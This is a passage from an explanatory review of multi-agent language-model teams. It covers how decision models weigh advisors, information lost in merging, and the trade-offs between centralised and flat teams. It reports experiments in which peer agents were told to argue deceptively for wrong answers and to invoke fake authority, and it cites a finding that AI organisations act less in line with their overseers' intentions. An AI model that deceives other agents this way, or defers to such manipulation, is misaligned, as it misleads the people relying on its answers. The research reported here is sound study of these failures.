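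These counts depend on judgements about wording. In both the court and parliamentary tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled each output and had to quote the passage that supported its label. Three people then labelled samples of 100 rulings and 100 reports. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.63 between Gemini and the human majority for the rulings and 0.68 for the reports. The human majority confirmed only 5 of the 15 planted errors that Gemini had labelled as adopted in the sampled rulings, so the true rate in court may be lower than 2.9%. In the parliamentary sample, Gemini and the human majority both found that 47% of cited claims had lost their limitations, but individual annotators' figures ranged from 14% to 85%. The comparisons between models are therefore more trustworthy than the absolute rate.

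### Telling the decision model its duties

The lists of duties are short and direct. The area chair's first duty is to combine the reviewers' arguments "by evidential quality, not by counting votes". The program chair has to decide independently and inspect the dissenting reviews in disputed cases. The judge has to rely on legal merit and the evidence in the record, and the committee chair has to distinguish uncertain evidence from established findings.

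These instructions reduced majority following from 48% to 28%. That is 6 points below the rate at which the models contradicted the actual decision after reading only the paper with the same kind of prompt, so on balance the one specific reviewer now had more influence than the three generic ones. The share of cited claims that lost both limitations fell from 47% to 33%. The chairs also cited more claims under these instructions, so Xie and colleagues checked the 723 claims that appeared in the reports under both prompts. The instructions restored a limitation to 139 of these claims, but another 51 lost both limitations. In court, the share of rulings that named counsel's error rose from 9% to 25%, while the share that adopted it stayed at about 3%.

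The effect varied widely between models. Qwen followed the generic majority much less often once it had the list, but it still dropped limitations at the same rate. Claude Opus 5 barely changed on either measure.

The duties also made the models more likely to reject good advice. In the control package, where three specific reviewers supported the actual decision, agreement with them fell from 99% to 91%, and for GPT-5.6 Sol it fell from 99% to 84%. Averaged over all eight models, the duties brought decisions about 21 points closer to the actual outcome when the majority was vague and opposed that outcome, and moved them about 8 points further away when the majority was specific and supported it. For a team that met only these two situations, the duties would improve decisions on average if vague, mistaken majorities made up more than about 28% of cases. A team whose advisors are usually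 well informed might do better without the duties.

RI-Bench has no control group in which the same model reads the same material without being in charge. A model that only summarises a folder of evidence might drop just as many limitations, so the results don't show that final authority causes the failures. The decision models also couldn't ask advisors questions or request revisions. Some of the differences between models may be due to chance. When Xie and colleagues reran GPT-5.6 Sol on 20 difficult cases per test, its average score across the tests was higher than on the same cases in the main run, by 8 points with the role-only prompt and 12 points with the prompt that included the duties.

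General ability predicted the results poorly. GLM-5.3 ranks third among the eight models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of ten capability tests, but it had the lowest average across RI-Bench with the role-only prompt. Claude Opus 5 came first on both. A designer who picks the most capable affordable model as the decision model can't assume it will handle advice well.

### Advisors who argue for a wrong answer

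The generic reviewers in RI-Bench put only mild pressure on the decision model. Ko and colleagues put much more pressure on their representative agent, which decides alone after reading five peers' opinions. They told some peers to argue as persuasively as possible for a wrong answer, and some prompts allowed fictional sources or fake authority. All the misleading peers on a question supported the same wrong answer.

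The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy on two kinds of question and Qwen2.5 14B's on one. All the peers ran on the same model as the representative. The STEM questions come from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. The stereotype questions are ambiguous ones from BBQ, a test of social bias. Their text doesn't contain the answer, so the correct response is "unknown".

| Misleading peers out of five | GPT-4o, STEM | Qwen2.5 14B, STEM | GPT-4o, gender stereotypes |
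|---|---|---|---|
| No peers at all | 46.8% | 42.2% | 95.9% |
| 0 | 53.8% | 42.5% | 97.4% |
| 1 | 51.0% | 42.8% | 97.8% |
| 2 | 47.8% | 40.8% | 96.3% |
| 3 | 41.2% | 26.5% | 82.7% |
| 4 | 29.3% | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| 5 | 19.5% | 8.3% | 16.7% |

Honest peers helped GPT-4o on the STEM questions and made little difference elsewhere. One or two misleading peers did little harm, but accuracy dropped sharply once they became the majority. With three misleading peers, both models did worse than they had alone. With five, GPT-4o gave the correct answer, "unknown", to only about one in six of the stereotype questions, although it had got nearly all of them right by itself.

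A model trained to reason at length before answering resisted misleading peers only somewhat better. Ko and colleagues used o4-mini as the representative, with GPT-4o as the peers. On the ambiguous gender questions, its accuracy fell from 97.5% with no misleading peers to 48.1% with four and 21.5% with five. On questions where the text contained the answer, its accuracy fell from 94.3% to 58.2% with five.

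In a follow-up, Ko and colleagues asked representatives to explain their decisions. One question gave a witness's account of a fight outside a bar, in which a man threw a bottle at a bartender who had refused to serve him, and asked who started the fight. Three of the five peers said that nobody could tell. The representative agreed with them and explicitly cited "the majority of the responses", although a model's explanation doesn't always match how it reached its answer.

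The prompt may account for much of this deference. The representative's instructions were to choose the correct answer "based on the responses generated by other agents" and not to explain its reasoning. A model that defers to five unanimous peers is arguably following those instructions. The RI-Bench results suggest that a prompt calling for independent judgement would have reduced the effect, though Ko and colleagues didn't test one. Most of their models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

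#### Stronger peers, longer arguments and rhetoric

The ability of the misleading peers mattered as well as their number. With Qwen2.5 7B as the representative and three misleading peers of the same model, accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 29.9%. Replacing those peers with the larger Qwen2.5 14B lowered it to 22.6%. With the 14B model as the representative, accuracy rose from 31.3% to 37.4% when the misleading peers were the 7B model instead of the 14B.

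Ko and colleagues describe this as an effect of "perceived expertise", but the representative was not given the models' names. It could judge expertise only from the text, and a stronger model may simply argue better for a wrong answer. A shared model family may also matter. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5 14B misled both Qwen representatives more than GPT-4o did, although GPT-4o is generally more capable. But on the stereotype questions, GPT-4o misled the smaller Qwen representative more than Qwen2.5 14B did. An effect of model family would fit Han and colleagues' finding that hubs agreed more often with advisors running on the same model as the hub.

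To test the effect of length, Ko and colleagues extended a single misleading peer's argument from one sentence to three paragraphs, while the honest peers kept to one sentence. On stereotype questions whose text contained clear evidence for the right answer, Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy fell by about 10 points, from 81.4% to 71.9% on gender and from 91.4% to 81.2% on race. The longer argument gave the misleading peer more room to cast doubt on that evidence. Accuracy hardly changed on the ambiguous versions of these questions, and on MMLU-Pro it dropped by less than 3 points in every subject group for both sizes of Qwen.

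The effect of rhetoric was just as uneven. Ko and colleagues told the misleading peers to stress their own credibility, to present structured logic and evidence, or to appeal to emotion. None of these styles lowered Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy further, and some slightly raised it. All three lowered the larger Qwen's accuracy on the ambiguous stereotype questions, by up to 7 points, but not on those with clear evidence. On MMLU-Pro, the appeals to credibility and logic misled it most. Ko and colleagues infer that models with better social reasoning may be easier to persuade, but a comparison of two models from one family is weak evidence for this.

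### Information lost when reports are merged

A decision model can fail by leaving out something important that an advisor told it, even when nobody misleads it. Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) measured this failure, called synthesis loss, in *AGENTCOLLABBENCH*, a benchmark of 900 tasks in software engineering, data engineering and DevOps (deploying and running software).

In 232 of the tasks, one agent received a tracer, a distinctive code attached to information that the team needed. For example, the code CONTAINER-SECURITY-REGISTRY-SCAN-2024 stood for a rule that all software images must come from an approved private registry. Mazumder and colleagues followed the code from one agent to the next. They counted a synthesis loss when the code appeared word for word in the output of at least one agent that reported to a merging agent, but not in the merging agent's own output.

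One study examined 45 tasks in which several agents report to one that merges their work, and ran each task with four models, for a total of 180 runs. The tracer, an item tracked from agent to agent, failed to get all the way through in 90 runs. In 47 of these, the merging agent received the tracer but dropped it, a failure called synthesis loss. In 22 others, the tracer never reached the merging agent, and in the remaining 21, a later agent dropped it. Synthesis loss occurred in about a quarter of all runs, ranging from 6 of 45 for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to 22 of 45 for the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B.

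In the registry example, two agents reported to the merging agent, which ran on GPT 4.1 mini. One of them labelled the rule a critical security constraint, but the merging agent left it out of the configuration file it produced for deploying the software. The file was otherwise complete, so it would have passed a test that only checked for completeness.

Merging reports seems to be riskier than passing messages along. When agents worked in a single line, GPT 4.1 mini dropped the tracer at 16% of the steps where it could have passed it on, compared with 33% in the merging teams. For Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the figures were 3% and 16%. Mazumder and colleagues conclude that an agent comparing several reports tends to discard a constraint that appears in only one of them. But they designed each task for a particular team structure, so the tasks differed as well as the structures.

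The losses may also be less serious than the counts suggest, because a model could drop the tracer's code and still keep the rule. Mazumder and colleagues confirmed that none of the 47 merged outputs contained any of the words in the code. But an output could include "Keep all raw records for 97 days" without sharing a whole word with DATA-POLICY-RTN97DAYS-PII500MS, the code for a rule that included this requirement. In the two examples they describe in detail, however, the rule itself did disappear.

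The tendency to drop what only one advisor reports could also help. In another set of tasks, Mazumder and colleagues gave one agent a false fact and counted how many later responses relied on it. Teams with a merging agent had the lowest rate of the five structures for all four models, from 7% of responses with GPT 4.1 mini to 26% with Llama. The differences between structures were statistically significant only for Llama, so the evidence is weak. If the pattern holds up, the merging agent may filter out some errors for the same reason that it loses constraints, which is that only one advisor reported them. A designer would then want the merging agent to check claims from a single advisor, since always keeping them would let more errors through.

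#### Facts that never reach the decision model

In 21 of the 22 runs where the tracer code never reached the merging agent, the agent that first received it never wrote it in any message. A decision model likewise can't use a fact that none of its advisors report.

Psychologists study this problem in people with a task called a hidden profile. Everyone in the group knows the facts that favour a wrong option, while the facts that favour the right one are divided among the members. Each member therefore starts out favouring the wrong option, and the group can find the right one only by pooling what its members know. Anthropic gave such tasks to groups of agents in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). According to a summary by Xie and colleagues, the groups failed to combine decisive private evidence reliably. An agent may never share its decisive fact, or the others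 may give it too little weight once it is shared.

Adding a decision model wouldn't be enough to solve this. A model that took only the advisors' preferred options from the discussion would have the same difficulty. One that asked every advisor for its evidence before hearing any preferences might do better, because it would get the facts before an early majority could form.

### Correct minorities that lose the discussion

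A decision model has an advantage over a vote when a minority of the advisors is right. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) show how often teams lose this advantage during discussion. They ran 7,300 tasks in medicine, finance, coding, ethics and other subjects, with teams of different sizes and structures. The teams got 3,543 tasks wrong, 3,211 of them after more than one round of discussion.

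On the six datasets other than coding, the initial majority was wrong in about 61% of discussions, and the team recovered in only about a third of those. In 13.5% of discussions, an agent in the minority started with the right answer but failed to change the outcome, while in 5.8% such an agent succeeded. The gap was widest on ethical questions, where correct minorities failed in 28.8% of discussions and succeeded in 1.9%.

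Pitre and colleagues had language models label what went wrong in the 3,211 failed discussions, and checked the labels against human annotations of 200 of them. They found problems with reaching agreement or making the final decision in 83.4%, and failures to recover from an error in 94.9%. A team that ends with a wrong answer has by definition not recovered, so the second figure is less informative than it looks. A comparison with 500 successful discussions is more useful. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both groups, but a wrong framing of the question persisted through the discussion in 60% of the failures and only 8% of the successes. Coordination failures appeared in 53% of the failed discussions and 14% of the successful ones.

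Failures by a moderator or hierarchy were one of the largest categories of error, with more than 600 distinct descriptions. One discussion can produce several descriptions, so the count doesn't measure the share of teams whose moderator failed.

Pitre and colleagues compared teams on the same questions and found that putting a team under a hierarchy made answers switch back and forth less often, but didn't reduce the overall failure rate or the rate of premature agreement. Anthropic reported that a "CEO hierarchy" prompt made little difference in game development. Expanding teams from three agents to seven didn't significantly reduce failures either, and correct minorities lost more often in the larger teams.

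Pitre and colleagues recommend that a supervisor question unsupported claims, track disagreements and verify competing answers before choosing one. They also warn against relying on the agents' stated confidence, which rose during discussion even when the answers were wrong. This is a problem for any rule that weights advisors by stated confidence. Better evidence helped most in their experiments. On two sets of questions that require combining several facts, giving the agents a way to look up information cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%.

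## Accuracy, cost and failures compared with other structures

Every way of combining models loses some information and lets some mistakes through, so a decision model's weaknesses matter only in comparison with the alternatives. Much of the evidence comes from the scaling study by Kim and colleagues, who gave the same tasks to single agents and four kinds of team.

### Five structures on the same tasks

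Kim and colleagues chose tasks in which an agent must act many times, starts with incomplete information and has to change its plans as it learns more. Finance Agent has 50 questions for an entry-level analyst that would each take an expert 15 to 30 minutes. In BrowseComp-Plus, the agent has to find facts by combining information from several websites. WorkBench consists of office jobs such as handling email and calendars, and in PlanCraft the agent has to make objects in the game Minecraft. The researchers used 100 tasks from each of the last three.

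The single agent could take up to ten steps per task. In the independent team, three agents worked separately. In peer discussion, three agents worked for three rounds of up to three steps each and chose the answer by vote. In the centralised team, an orchestrator directed three sub-agents for up to five rounds, again with three steps per agent per round. The hybrid team added some direct messages between the sub-agents.

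The first version of the study ran each structure with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on all four benchmarks, for a total of 180 configurations. This table gives success rates averaged over the nine models. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the relative changes the researchers reported.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Peer discussion | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
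| Finance Agent | 34.9% | about 55% | 60.9% | 63.1% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 31.8% | about 21% | 34.7% | 31.9% |
| WorkBench | 62.9% | about 56% | 66.4% | 62.1% |
| PlanCraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 33.2% | 28.2% |

Kim and colleagues usually report these results as percentage changes from the single agent's score. The centralised team scored 81% higher on financial analysis, a gain of 28 percentage points. On web navigation, peer discussion improved the score by 9.2% and the centralised team by 0.2%, a difference of less than 3 percentage points. Every team did worse than the single agent on PlanCraft, with losses ranging from 39% for the hybrid team to 70% for the independent team. These figures are the same in the latest version of the study.

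The researchers attribute the contrast to differences in how the tasks are structured. In a financial question, one agent can study revenue while a second looks at costs and a third compares competitors, and none has to wait for the others. In PlanCraft, each action changes the materials that remain, so an agent's plan soon goes out of date if another agent acts first. The agents also have to use part of a fixed budget to tell one another what has changed.

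Most of the gain on Finance Agent doesn't depend on a central authority. Three agents that never communicated scored about 20 points more than one agent, and peer discussion added about 6 more. The centralised team scored 2 points higher than peer discussion, a difference of one question out of 50 per model.

Some of the 20 points may come from a higher limit on steps. Kim and colleagues gave every structure the same prompts and tools, and say they also matched total reasoning tokens and maximum steps. But by the limits they list, the three sub-agents of a centralised team could take 45 steps in total, while the single agent could take ten.

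The breakdown by company is hard to reconcile with the reported averages. Centralised success on Finance Agent is listed as 74% for Google's models, 64% for Anthropic's and 79% for OpenAI's. These figures average 72%, but the reported average is 63%. All three companies' models show a gain, but its size for any one company is uncertain.

### What changed as the study grew

The latest version adds two coding benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified, models repair real software projects, and in Terminal-Bench, they carry out tasks by typing commands. Eight models attempted 20 tasks from each benchmark with all five structures, which brings the total to 260 configurations.

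To predict which structure suits a new task, Kim and colleagues fitted an equation that estimates success from the model's general ability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's success rate, and several measures of coordination. In the first version, it accounted for 51% of the variation in results held back from the fitting. With the coding benchmarks included, this fell to 37%, or 41% when they measured ability by each model's average score as a single agent.

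The finding they now consider the most reliable is *capability saturation*, which means that a team has less to offer when a single agent already does well. In the first version of the equation, the predicted effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.063 − 0.408 × P

where P is the single agent's success rate, expressed as a number of standard deviations above or below the average. The effect turns negative when P exceeds 0.154, which the researchers convert to a success rate of about 45%. The threshold can only be approximate, since a value slightly above the average should lie slightly above the average success rate, which was 46.6%. On the coding benchmarks, the 45% rule fitted 15 of the 16 pairings of model and benchmark. With 20 tasks per pairing, though, each success rate has a margin of error of roughly 20 points.

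The statistical support for saturation is weaker than it first looks. Results from the same benchmark tend to be similar, so 260 configurations provide less information than 260 unrelated experiments. When Kim and colleagues adjusted for this, the single agent's success rate remained a significant predictor (p = 0.004), which they count as confirmation of saturation. But that term mostly reflects how hard the task is, as they noted in the first version of their paper. The direct test of saturation is the term that combines the single agent's success rate with the number of agents, and its p-value rose to 0.105 after the adjustment.

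In the first version, the strongest effect in the equation was that teams lose most on tasks with many tools, because coordinating tool use takes up part of each agent's budget. With the more cautious method, this effect is no longer significant (p = 0.205), and the researchers describe it as a directional pattern. The first version also gave the hybrid's success rate on WorkBench, the benchmark with the most tools, as 62% in one passage and 21% in another. The revised version drops the claim that errors spread further when there are more tools, because the coefficient changed sign and is now indistinguishable from zero.

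The equation uses a single value per structure for measures such as overhead, redundancy and error amplification, so a centralised team has the same values on every benchmark. With only five structures, no analysis can determine which of these properties accounts for a difference between structures.

#### A test on newer models

Kim and colleagues then tried three models that they had not used to fit the equation, all on BrowseComp-Plus.

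| Model | Single agent | Independent | Peer discussion | Centralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 35% | 48% | 48% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 40% | 50% | 44% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 36% | 40% | 48% | 40% |

Peer discussion's advantage over centralised teams on web navigation did not carry over to the three newer models. On average, centralised teams scored 46.7%, peer discussion 46.0% and single agents 38.3%. The original difference between +9.2% for peer discussion and +0.2% for centralised teams may therefore be specific to the nine earlier models rather than to web navigation.

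The equation predicted that the hybrid would be best for each of the three models, which was wrong in every case. The same method had picked the best structure for 87% of held-out configurations in the original benchmarks, but a designer with a new model or an unfamiliar task shouldn't expect that rate. The saturation effect, where a team adds less when the single agent is already strong, held up better. GPT-5.2 had the strongest single agent and gained 3 points from the best team, while the two Gemini models gained 14 each.

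### Three ways to count errors

Kim and colleagues define error amplification as

A = E(team) / E(single agent)

where E is the probability of failure. A value of 2 would mean that the team fails twice as often as one agent. They report 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for peer discussion, 5.1 for hybrids and 4.4 for centralised teams.

The latest version of the paper labels 17.2 and 4.4 as "trace-level" values, which the researchers obtained by analysing the recorded text of each run, and defines a separate measure for whole tasks. The figures can't be ratios of failed tasks, because single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks on average, and 17.2 times that would be more than 900%. Based on the success rates, independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks, or 1.18 times as often as single agents, and centralised teams failed on 53.7%, or 1.01 times as often.

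The same study also counted factual errors. Teams with an orchestrator or peer discussion made 22.7% fewer than single agents on average, while independent teams made 4.6% more. Centralised teams reduce errors on this measure, but multiply them by more than four on the trace-level measure.

Both could be true, because several agents working for several rounds write far more text than one agent does, and more text contains more mistakes, many of which never affect the answer. We can safely conclude that an orchestrator or a round of discussion removes some of the errors that separate agents leave in. On whole tasks, independent teams failed about 1.17 times as often as centralised ones, so the figures don't show that they fail four times as often.

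The kinds of error differ more clearly. Single agents left out facts or conditions established earlier in 16% to 25% of cases, depending on the benchmark, compared with 8.3% for centralised teams. Centralised teams also contradicted themselves less often, in 9.1% of cases compared with 12% to 19% for single agents. Mazumder and colleagues found that merging agents dropped a quarter of the constraints they were meant to preserve, but that result concerns a different comparison. A single agent can also lose information it read 20 steps earlier, and an orchestrator that restates the important points in every round may help the team retain them.

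Teams can fail in ways that a single agent can't, such as when one agent misunderstands another's message or two agents take the same job. These failures accounted for 1.8% of cases in centralised teams, 3.2% in peer discussion and 12.4% in hybrids. The hybrid had to keep its orchestrator and side conversations consistent, and its average success rate was no better than the centralised team's.

#### The missing vote

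The independent team is a weak baseline because the study joins its models' outputs end to end, so a correct majority cannot overrule a mistaken model. An independent team with a vote would have been a more useful comparison, because voting is the form of error correction that takes the least compute.

Voting works best on questions that a model can answer in one go. Kim and colleagues cite results on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, where accuracy kept rising as agents were added and reached 89% with five. They also cite work by Smit and colleagues in which debate between models did not reliably beat self-consistency, which means asking one model the same question repeatedly and taking the most common answer. Voting is less useful on longer tasks, because agents that have opened different files and taken different actions may no longer be answering the same question. In another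 study they cite, agents' pictures of an environment's current state overlapped by only 34% after ten interactions with it.

### What a centralised answer costs

To compare costs, Kim and colleagues count turns, meaning exchanges in which a model reasons and responds. Their measure of efficiency is

efficiency = S / (T / T₁)

where S is the success rate, T is the average number of turns the structure takes, and T₁ is the single agent's average. For a single agent T equals T₁, so its efficiency is simply its success rate. A team that succeeds equally often but takes twice as many turns has half the efficiency.

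The example below works through 100 average tasks from the four original benchmarks.

| | Single agent | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 46.6 | 46.3 |
| Turns | 720 | 2,770 |
| Turns per success | 15.5 | 59.8 |
| Efficiency | 0.466 | 0.120 |
| Reasoning tokens allowed | 480,000 | 480,000 |
| Reasoning tokens per turn | 667 | 173 |

The centralised team took 3.8 times as many turns to solve about the same number of tasks. If both really had the same 4,800 reasoning tokens per task, the team had about a quarter as many tokens per turn. This would explain the losses on PlanCraft, where an agent needs a long stretch of reasoning to keep track of its materials.

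Kim and colleagues report 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens for the single agent and 21.5 for the centralised team, a ratio of 3.1. The unit must be wrong, because 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens would leave about 15 tokens for each success. If the figures are successes per million tokens, they imply about 6,900 tokens per task for the single agent and 21,500 for the team, which is plausible. That would also mean the budgets weren't equal, unless the 4,800 reasoning tokens leave out the messages between agents. The ratio is more trustworthy than either number, and it suggests that a centralised team gets about a third as many successes from the same number of tokens.

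Even on Finance Agent, where centralising helped most, the team took about 44 turns per success and the single agent about 21, if the average number of turns applies there. The extra successes may still be worth it, since a wrong financial analysis can cost far more than the tokens.

A fairer comparison would allow the single agent repeated attempts for the same money. If three attempts each had an independent 34.9% chance of success, at least one would be right 72% of the time, compared with 63% for the centralised team. Attempts by one model tend to fail on the same questions, so the true figure would be lower, and the user would still need a way to recognise the right answer. Where an automatic test can do that, repeated attempts are a serious alternative to a team.

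Deployed products can cost more to run than these experiments. Anthropic reported that its multi-agent systems used about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Many of those tokens go to extra searching rather than coordination, so the figure doesn't measure how much central authority adds to the cost.

#### Waiting time

Working in parallel can save time even when it takes more model calls, but rounds of central control reduce the saving. Under the step limits set by Kim and colleagues, a centralised team makes up to 50 calls over five rounds, 45 by the sub-agents and five by the orchestrator. The sub-agents work in parallel, so only four calls per round, or 20 in all, must run in sequence. The single agent makes at most ten calls, so the team makes up to five times as many and, if all calls take equally long, needs up to twice the time. Peer discussion makes up to 27 calls but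 only nine in sequence, so it could finish about as fast as the single agent.

Waiting for the slowest sub-agent can delay a centralised team further. If each of three sub-agents has a 10% chance of getting stuck on a slow search, at least one will delay the round 27% of the time. With ten sub-agents, the chance is 65%. A designer can reduce the delay by letting the orchestrator proceed with the reports it has, at the risk of deciding without an important one.

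#### The size of the team

Turns grow faster than the number of agents. Kim and colleagues fitted the formula

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

where n is the number of agents. It gives about 24 turns for three agents, 69 for six and 157 for ten. The researchers conclude that, on a fixed budget, each agent's share of the reasoning becomes too small beyond three or four agents. The values for six and ten are extrapolations from small teams, however, and a separate experiment by the same researchers complicates the limit. With up to nine agents, teams running on Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. For the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, the centralised team improved little beyond five.

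*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) puts the efficient team size higher, at around eight agents. In its experiments, teams of engineering agents developed applications. Tokens per agent fell as the team grew to about eight, then rose again as coordination took up more of the work.

The minimum marks the team size at which each agent used the fewest tokens, but the total number of tokens kept rising throughout. If tokens per agent fell from 100,000 in a team of two to 60,000 in a team of eight, for example, the total would still rise from 200,000 to 480,000. The team that uses the fewest tokens in total is therefore the smallest one that can do the job. The number of tokens per agent also does not show whether the eighth agent made the application better.

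### Why comparisons of flat and hierarchical teams disagree

Researchers who directly compared hierarchies with flat teams have reached opposite conclusions. *OrgAgent* (2026) favours hierarchy, while Muralidharan and colleagues (2025) favour flat teams. Anthropic's "CEO hierarchy" prompt made little difference.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *OrgAgent* takes its definitions of flat and hierarchical organisations from management research. A flat organisation has short lines of communication, little supervision and much autonomy, but only loose control of complex work. A hierarchical organisation has several levels of authority, clearer roles and more structured coordination. OrgAgent's system has three layers, for governance, execution and compliance. If a team does better with this structure, the cause may be clear roles or a separate compliance check, neither of which requires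 one model to make the final decision.

Agachan and colleagues isolate a much smaller difference. They describe their teams using MOISE+, an older language for specifying organisations of software agents. MOISE+ separates the links between roles (acquaintance, communication or authority) from the rules about what each role must or may do. Their flat and hierarchical teams have the same roles and differ in one link, the Manager's authority over the workers. Comparing them can therefore show something about the effect of authority, which comparing two whole organisations mostly can't.

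At the other extreme, a chief-executive prompt gives one agent a title and tells the others to respect it, but the program may still pass the same messages to the same agents. If the title doesn't change what the leader reads or what the others must do, there is little reason to expect a different result.

#### Checkable answers and divisible tasks

The type of task may explain the rest of the disagreement. A central model should help when it can tell a right answer from a wrong one, and when the work divides into parts that advisors can do separately. Older research on software agents similarly concluded, in general, that the right form of organisation depends on the environment. Agachan and colleagues cite decades of this work on hierarchies, coalitions, teams and other forms, including an analysis of when the benefits of tree-shaped organisations outweigh their overhead.

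The four original benchmarks allow a rough test. Checkable answers are not enough to make centralising helpful. In PlanCraft, the game determines whether an agent has made the object, yet centralising halved the success rate. A check at the end helps researchers grade the task, but the orchestrator needs to recognise a bad plan before the agents carry it out and use up their materials.

Divisibility explains the results better, since it separates Finance Agent from PlanCraft. It doesn't explain WorkBench, where Kim and colleagues describe clear boundaries between subtasks but the centralised team gained nothing. Saturation explains that result, because the single agent already succeeded on 63% of WorkBench tasks. But saturation would also predict the losses on PlanCraft, where the single agent succeeded on 57%, and the gains on Finance Agent, where it succeeded on 35%. Four benchmarks are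 too few to show whether teams did worse on PlanCraft because the work was sequential or because a single agent was already good at it. An experiment to separate the two explanations would need hard sequential tasks and easy divisible ones.

The researchers' score for task complexity doesn't explain why centralising had opposite effects on Finance Agent and PlanCraft, because the two benchmarks score almost the same (0.407 and 0.419). The score is also calculated partly from how much teams were observed to lose on each benchmark, so it can't serve as independent evidence of what causes those losses.

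How well a task divides into parts and how often a single agent already succeeds at it are still better guides than a general preference for flat or hierarchical teams. A designer can try a single agent first. If it does poorly on work that splits into separate parts, several agents are likely to help. The designer can then decide whether they need a leader, a choice that made a difference of about 2 points on Finance Agent.

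#### Authority and the division of labour

The same difficulty affects claims about how well teams behave. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks and found that the teams were more effective but acted less in keeping with the values and intentions of the people responsible for the system.

Comparing an organisation with a single agent can't show that central authority caused a difference in results, because moving to an organisation also divides the work, narrows what each agent sees and adds computation. An agent that sees only its own part of a job may not notice that the whole plan would harm somebody, but this could also happen in a team of equals. If a leader passed down a goal without its ethical context, however, that would be a fault of the central structure.

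Separating these explanations would take at least two more kinds of team. One would keep the same roles and division of work but decide by vote. The other would keep the leader but show every agent the full task. If misbehaviour decreased only in the first, the leader's authority would be the more likely cause, and if it decreased only in the second, each agent's narrow view of the task would be. Without such controls, the result is a reason to be careful with teams of agents in general.

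### Depending on one model

A centralised team depends more on its decision model than a team of equals depends on any one member. Kim and colleagues tested this on BrowseComp-Plus by mixing stronger and weaker models in the same centralised team.

| Stronger and weaker model | All stronger | Weaker model leads | Weaker models advise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, GPT-5 nano | 34% | 21% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 3.7 | 43% | 42% | 37% |
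| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.0 Flash | 37% | 23% | 18% |

Replacing only the leader with a weaker model lowered the GPT and Gemini teams' scores by 13 and 14 points. Replacing the advisors lowered scores slightly more in all three families, and the researchers infer that the advisors' ability matters more than the leader's. But the two replacements differ by only 2 to 5 points on 100 tasks, which could easily be chance. Replacing the advisors also changes three models instead of one, and per model replaced, the leader mattered more for GPT and Gemini.

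The Claude results are doubtful because the study gives two scores for the team made up only of stronger Claude models, 43% in one passage and 32% in another. If 32% is correct, using a weaker leader improved the team by 10 points. In the latest version of the study, every mixed centralised team did worse than the corresponding team of stronger models.

Weak members did much less harm in peer discussion. One GPT-5 agent discussing with two GPT-5 nano agents scored 51%, about the same as three GPT-5 agents (50%). A centralised team using the same two models scored 21% when GPT-5 nano led. Peers can recognise a good argument from their strongest member, but in a centralised team that argument has to pass through the leader. The leader in these teams also divides up the work, so bad instructions may have done as much damage as bad decisions. Weak members did more harm in peer discussion between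 Gemini agents, where having two weaker members lowered the score from 43% to 37%.

A capable leader isn't always enough. A team of GPT-5 agents directed by Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 17%, while an all-Gemini team scored 37% and an all-GPT-5 team scored 34%. Estornell and colleagues found that advisors from different families helped their leader on two of three benchmarks, but that leader had been trained with those advisors. An untrained leader may misread unfamiliar models' reports or give them instructions they handle badly.

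#### A weak or faulty leader

The damage a bad leader does depends on how much weight its judgement carries. Suppose six advisors each judge yes-or-no claims correctly 70% of the time, a seventh model leads them, and all errors are independent. The leader's view can count as one vote among seven, or as three votes, as it does in the "self-reliant" setting of Han and colleagues when all agents are equally confident. The leader can also ignore the advice and decide alone.

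| Leader's own accuracy | Leader has one vote | Leader has three votes | Leader decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91.1% | 93.2% | 90% |
| 70% | 87.4% | 81.8% | 70% |
| 50% | 83.7% | 70.5% | 50% |
| 0% | 74.4% | 42.0% | 0% |

Giving the leader extra votes gains 2 points if the leader is excellent, but loses almost 6 if it is no better than its advisors and 13 if it only guesses. A designer who isn't sure that the leader is clearly better than its advisors therefore risks losing more from the extra votes than they could gain.

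The last row describes a leader that always gives the wrong answer, perhaps because of a software fault or because an attacker controls it. Computer scientists call a component that may send arbitrary false messages *Byzantine*, and they design systems to give correct results despite a limited number of them. A majority vote has this property. One hostile member out of seven lowers the accuracy in the example from 87.4% to 74.4%, which is still better than any single advisor. When the leader has final authority, a fault in the leader alone can make every answer wrong, however good the advisors are.

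A real decision model that reads its advisors' reasons would usually do better than one that decides alone. People would soon notice a fault that made it wrong every time, but an occasional fault is harder to find. If the decision model gets one claim in twenty wrong and nobody else sees its answer before the user does, the advisors can't object, even when all six were right. Sending the final text back to the advisors for one vote on whether it matches their findings would catch many of these errors, but would require six more calls.

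## Critique and the power to send work back

A decision model can ask other models to comment on its draft and still keep the draft unchanged. A decision model with revision authority can also reject a worker's draft and require a new one. Text goes back and forth in both processes, but they differ in who can change it and what ends the loop.

### When a critic advises

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which a separate critic advises a coding agent. The agent works until it declares the task finished. The critic then receives the task description and the agent's changes, and in some versions the full record of the agent's work. It lists the task's requirements, tests each one by running the program, and reports whether the work is done. The critic isn't allowed to alter the program.

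If the critic approves the program, the loop ends. If it objects, the agent receives a list of defects and gets another turn, and the system accepts the agent's next submission without further review. The agent therefore decides the final version and could submit the same program again.

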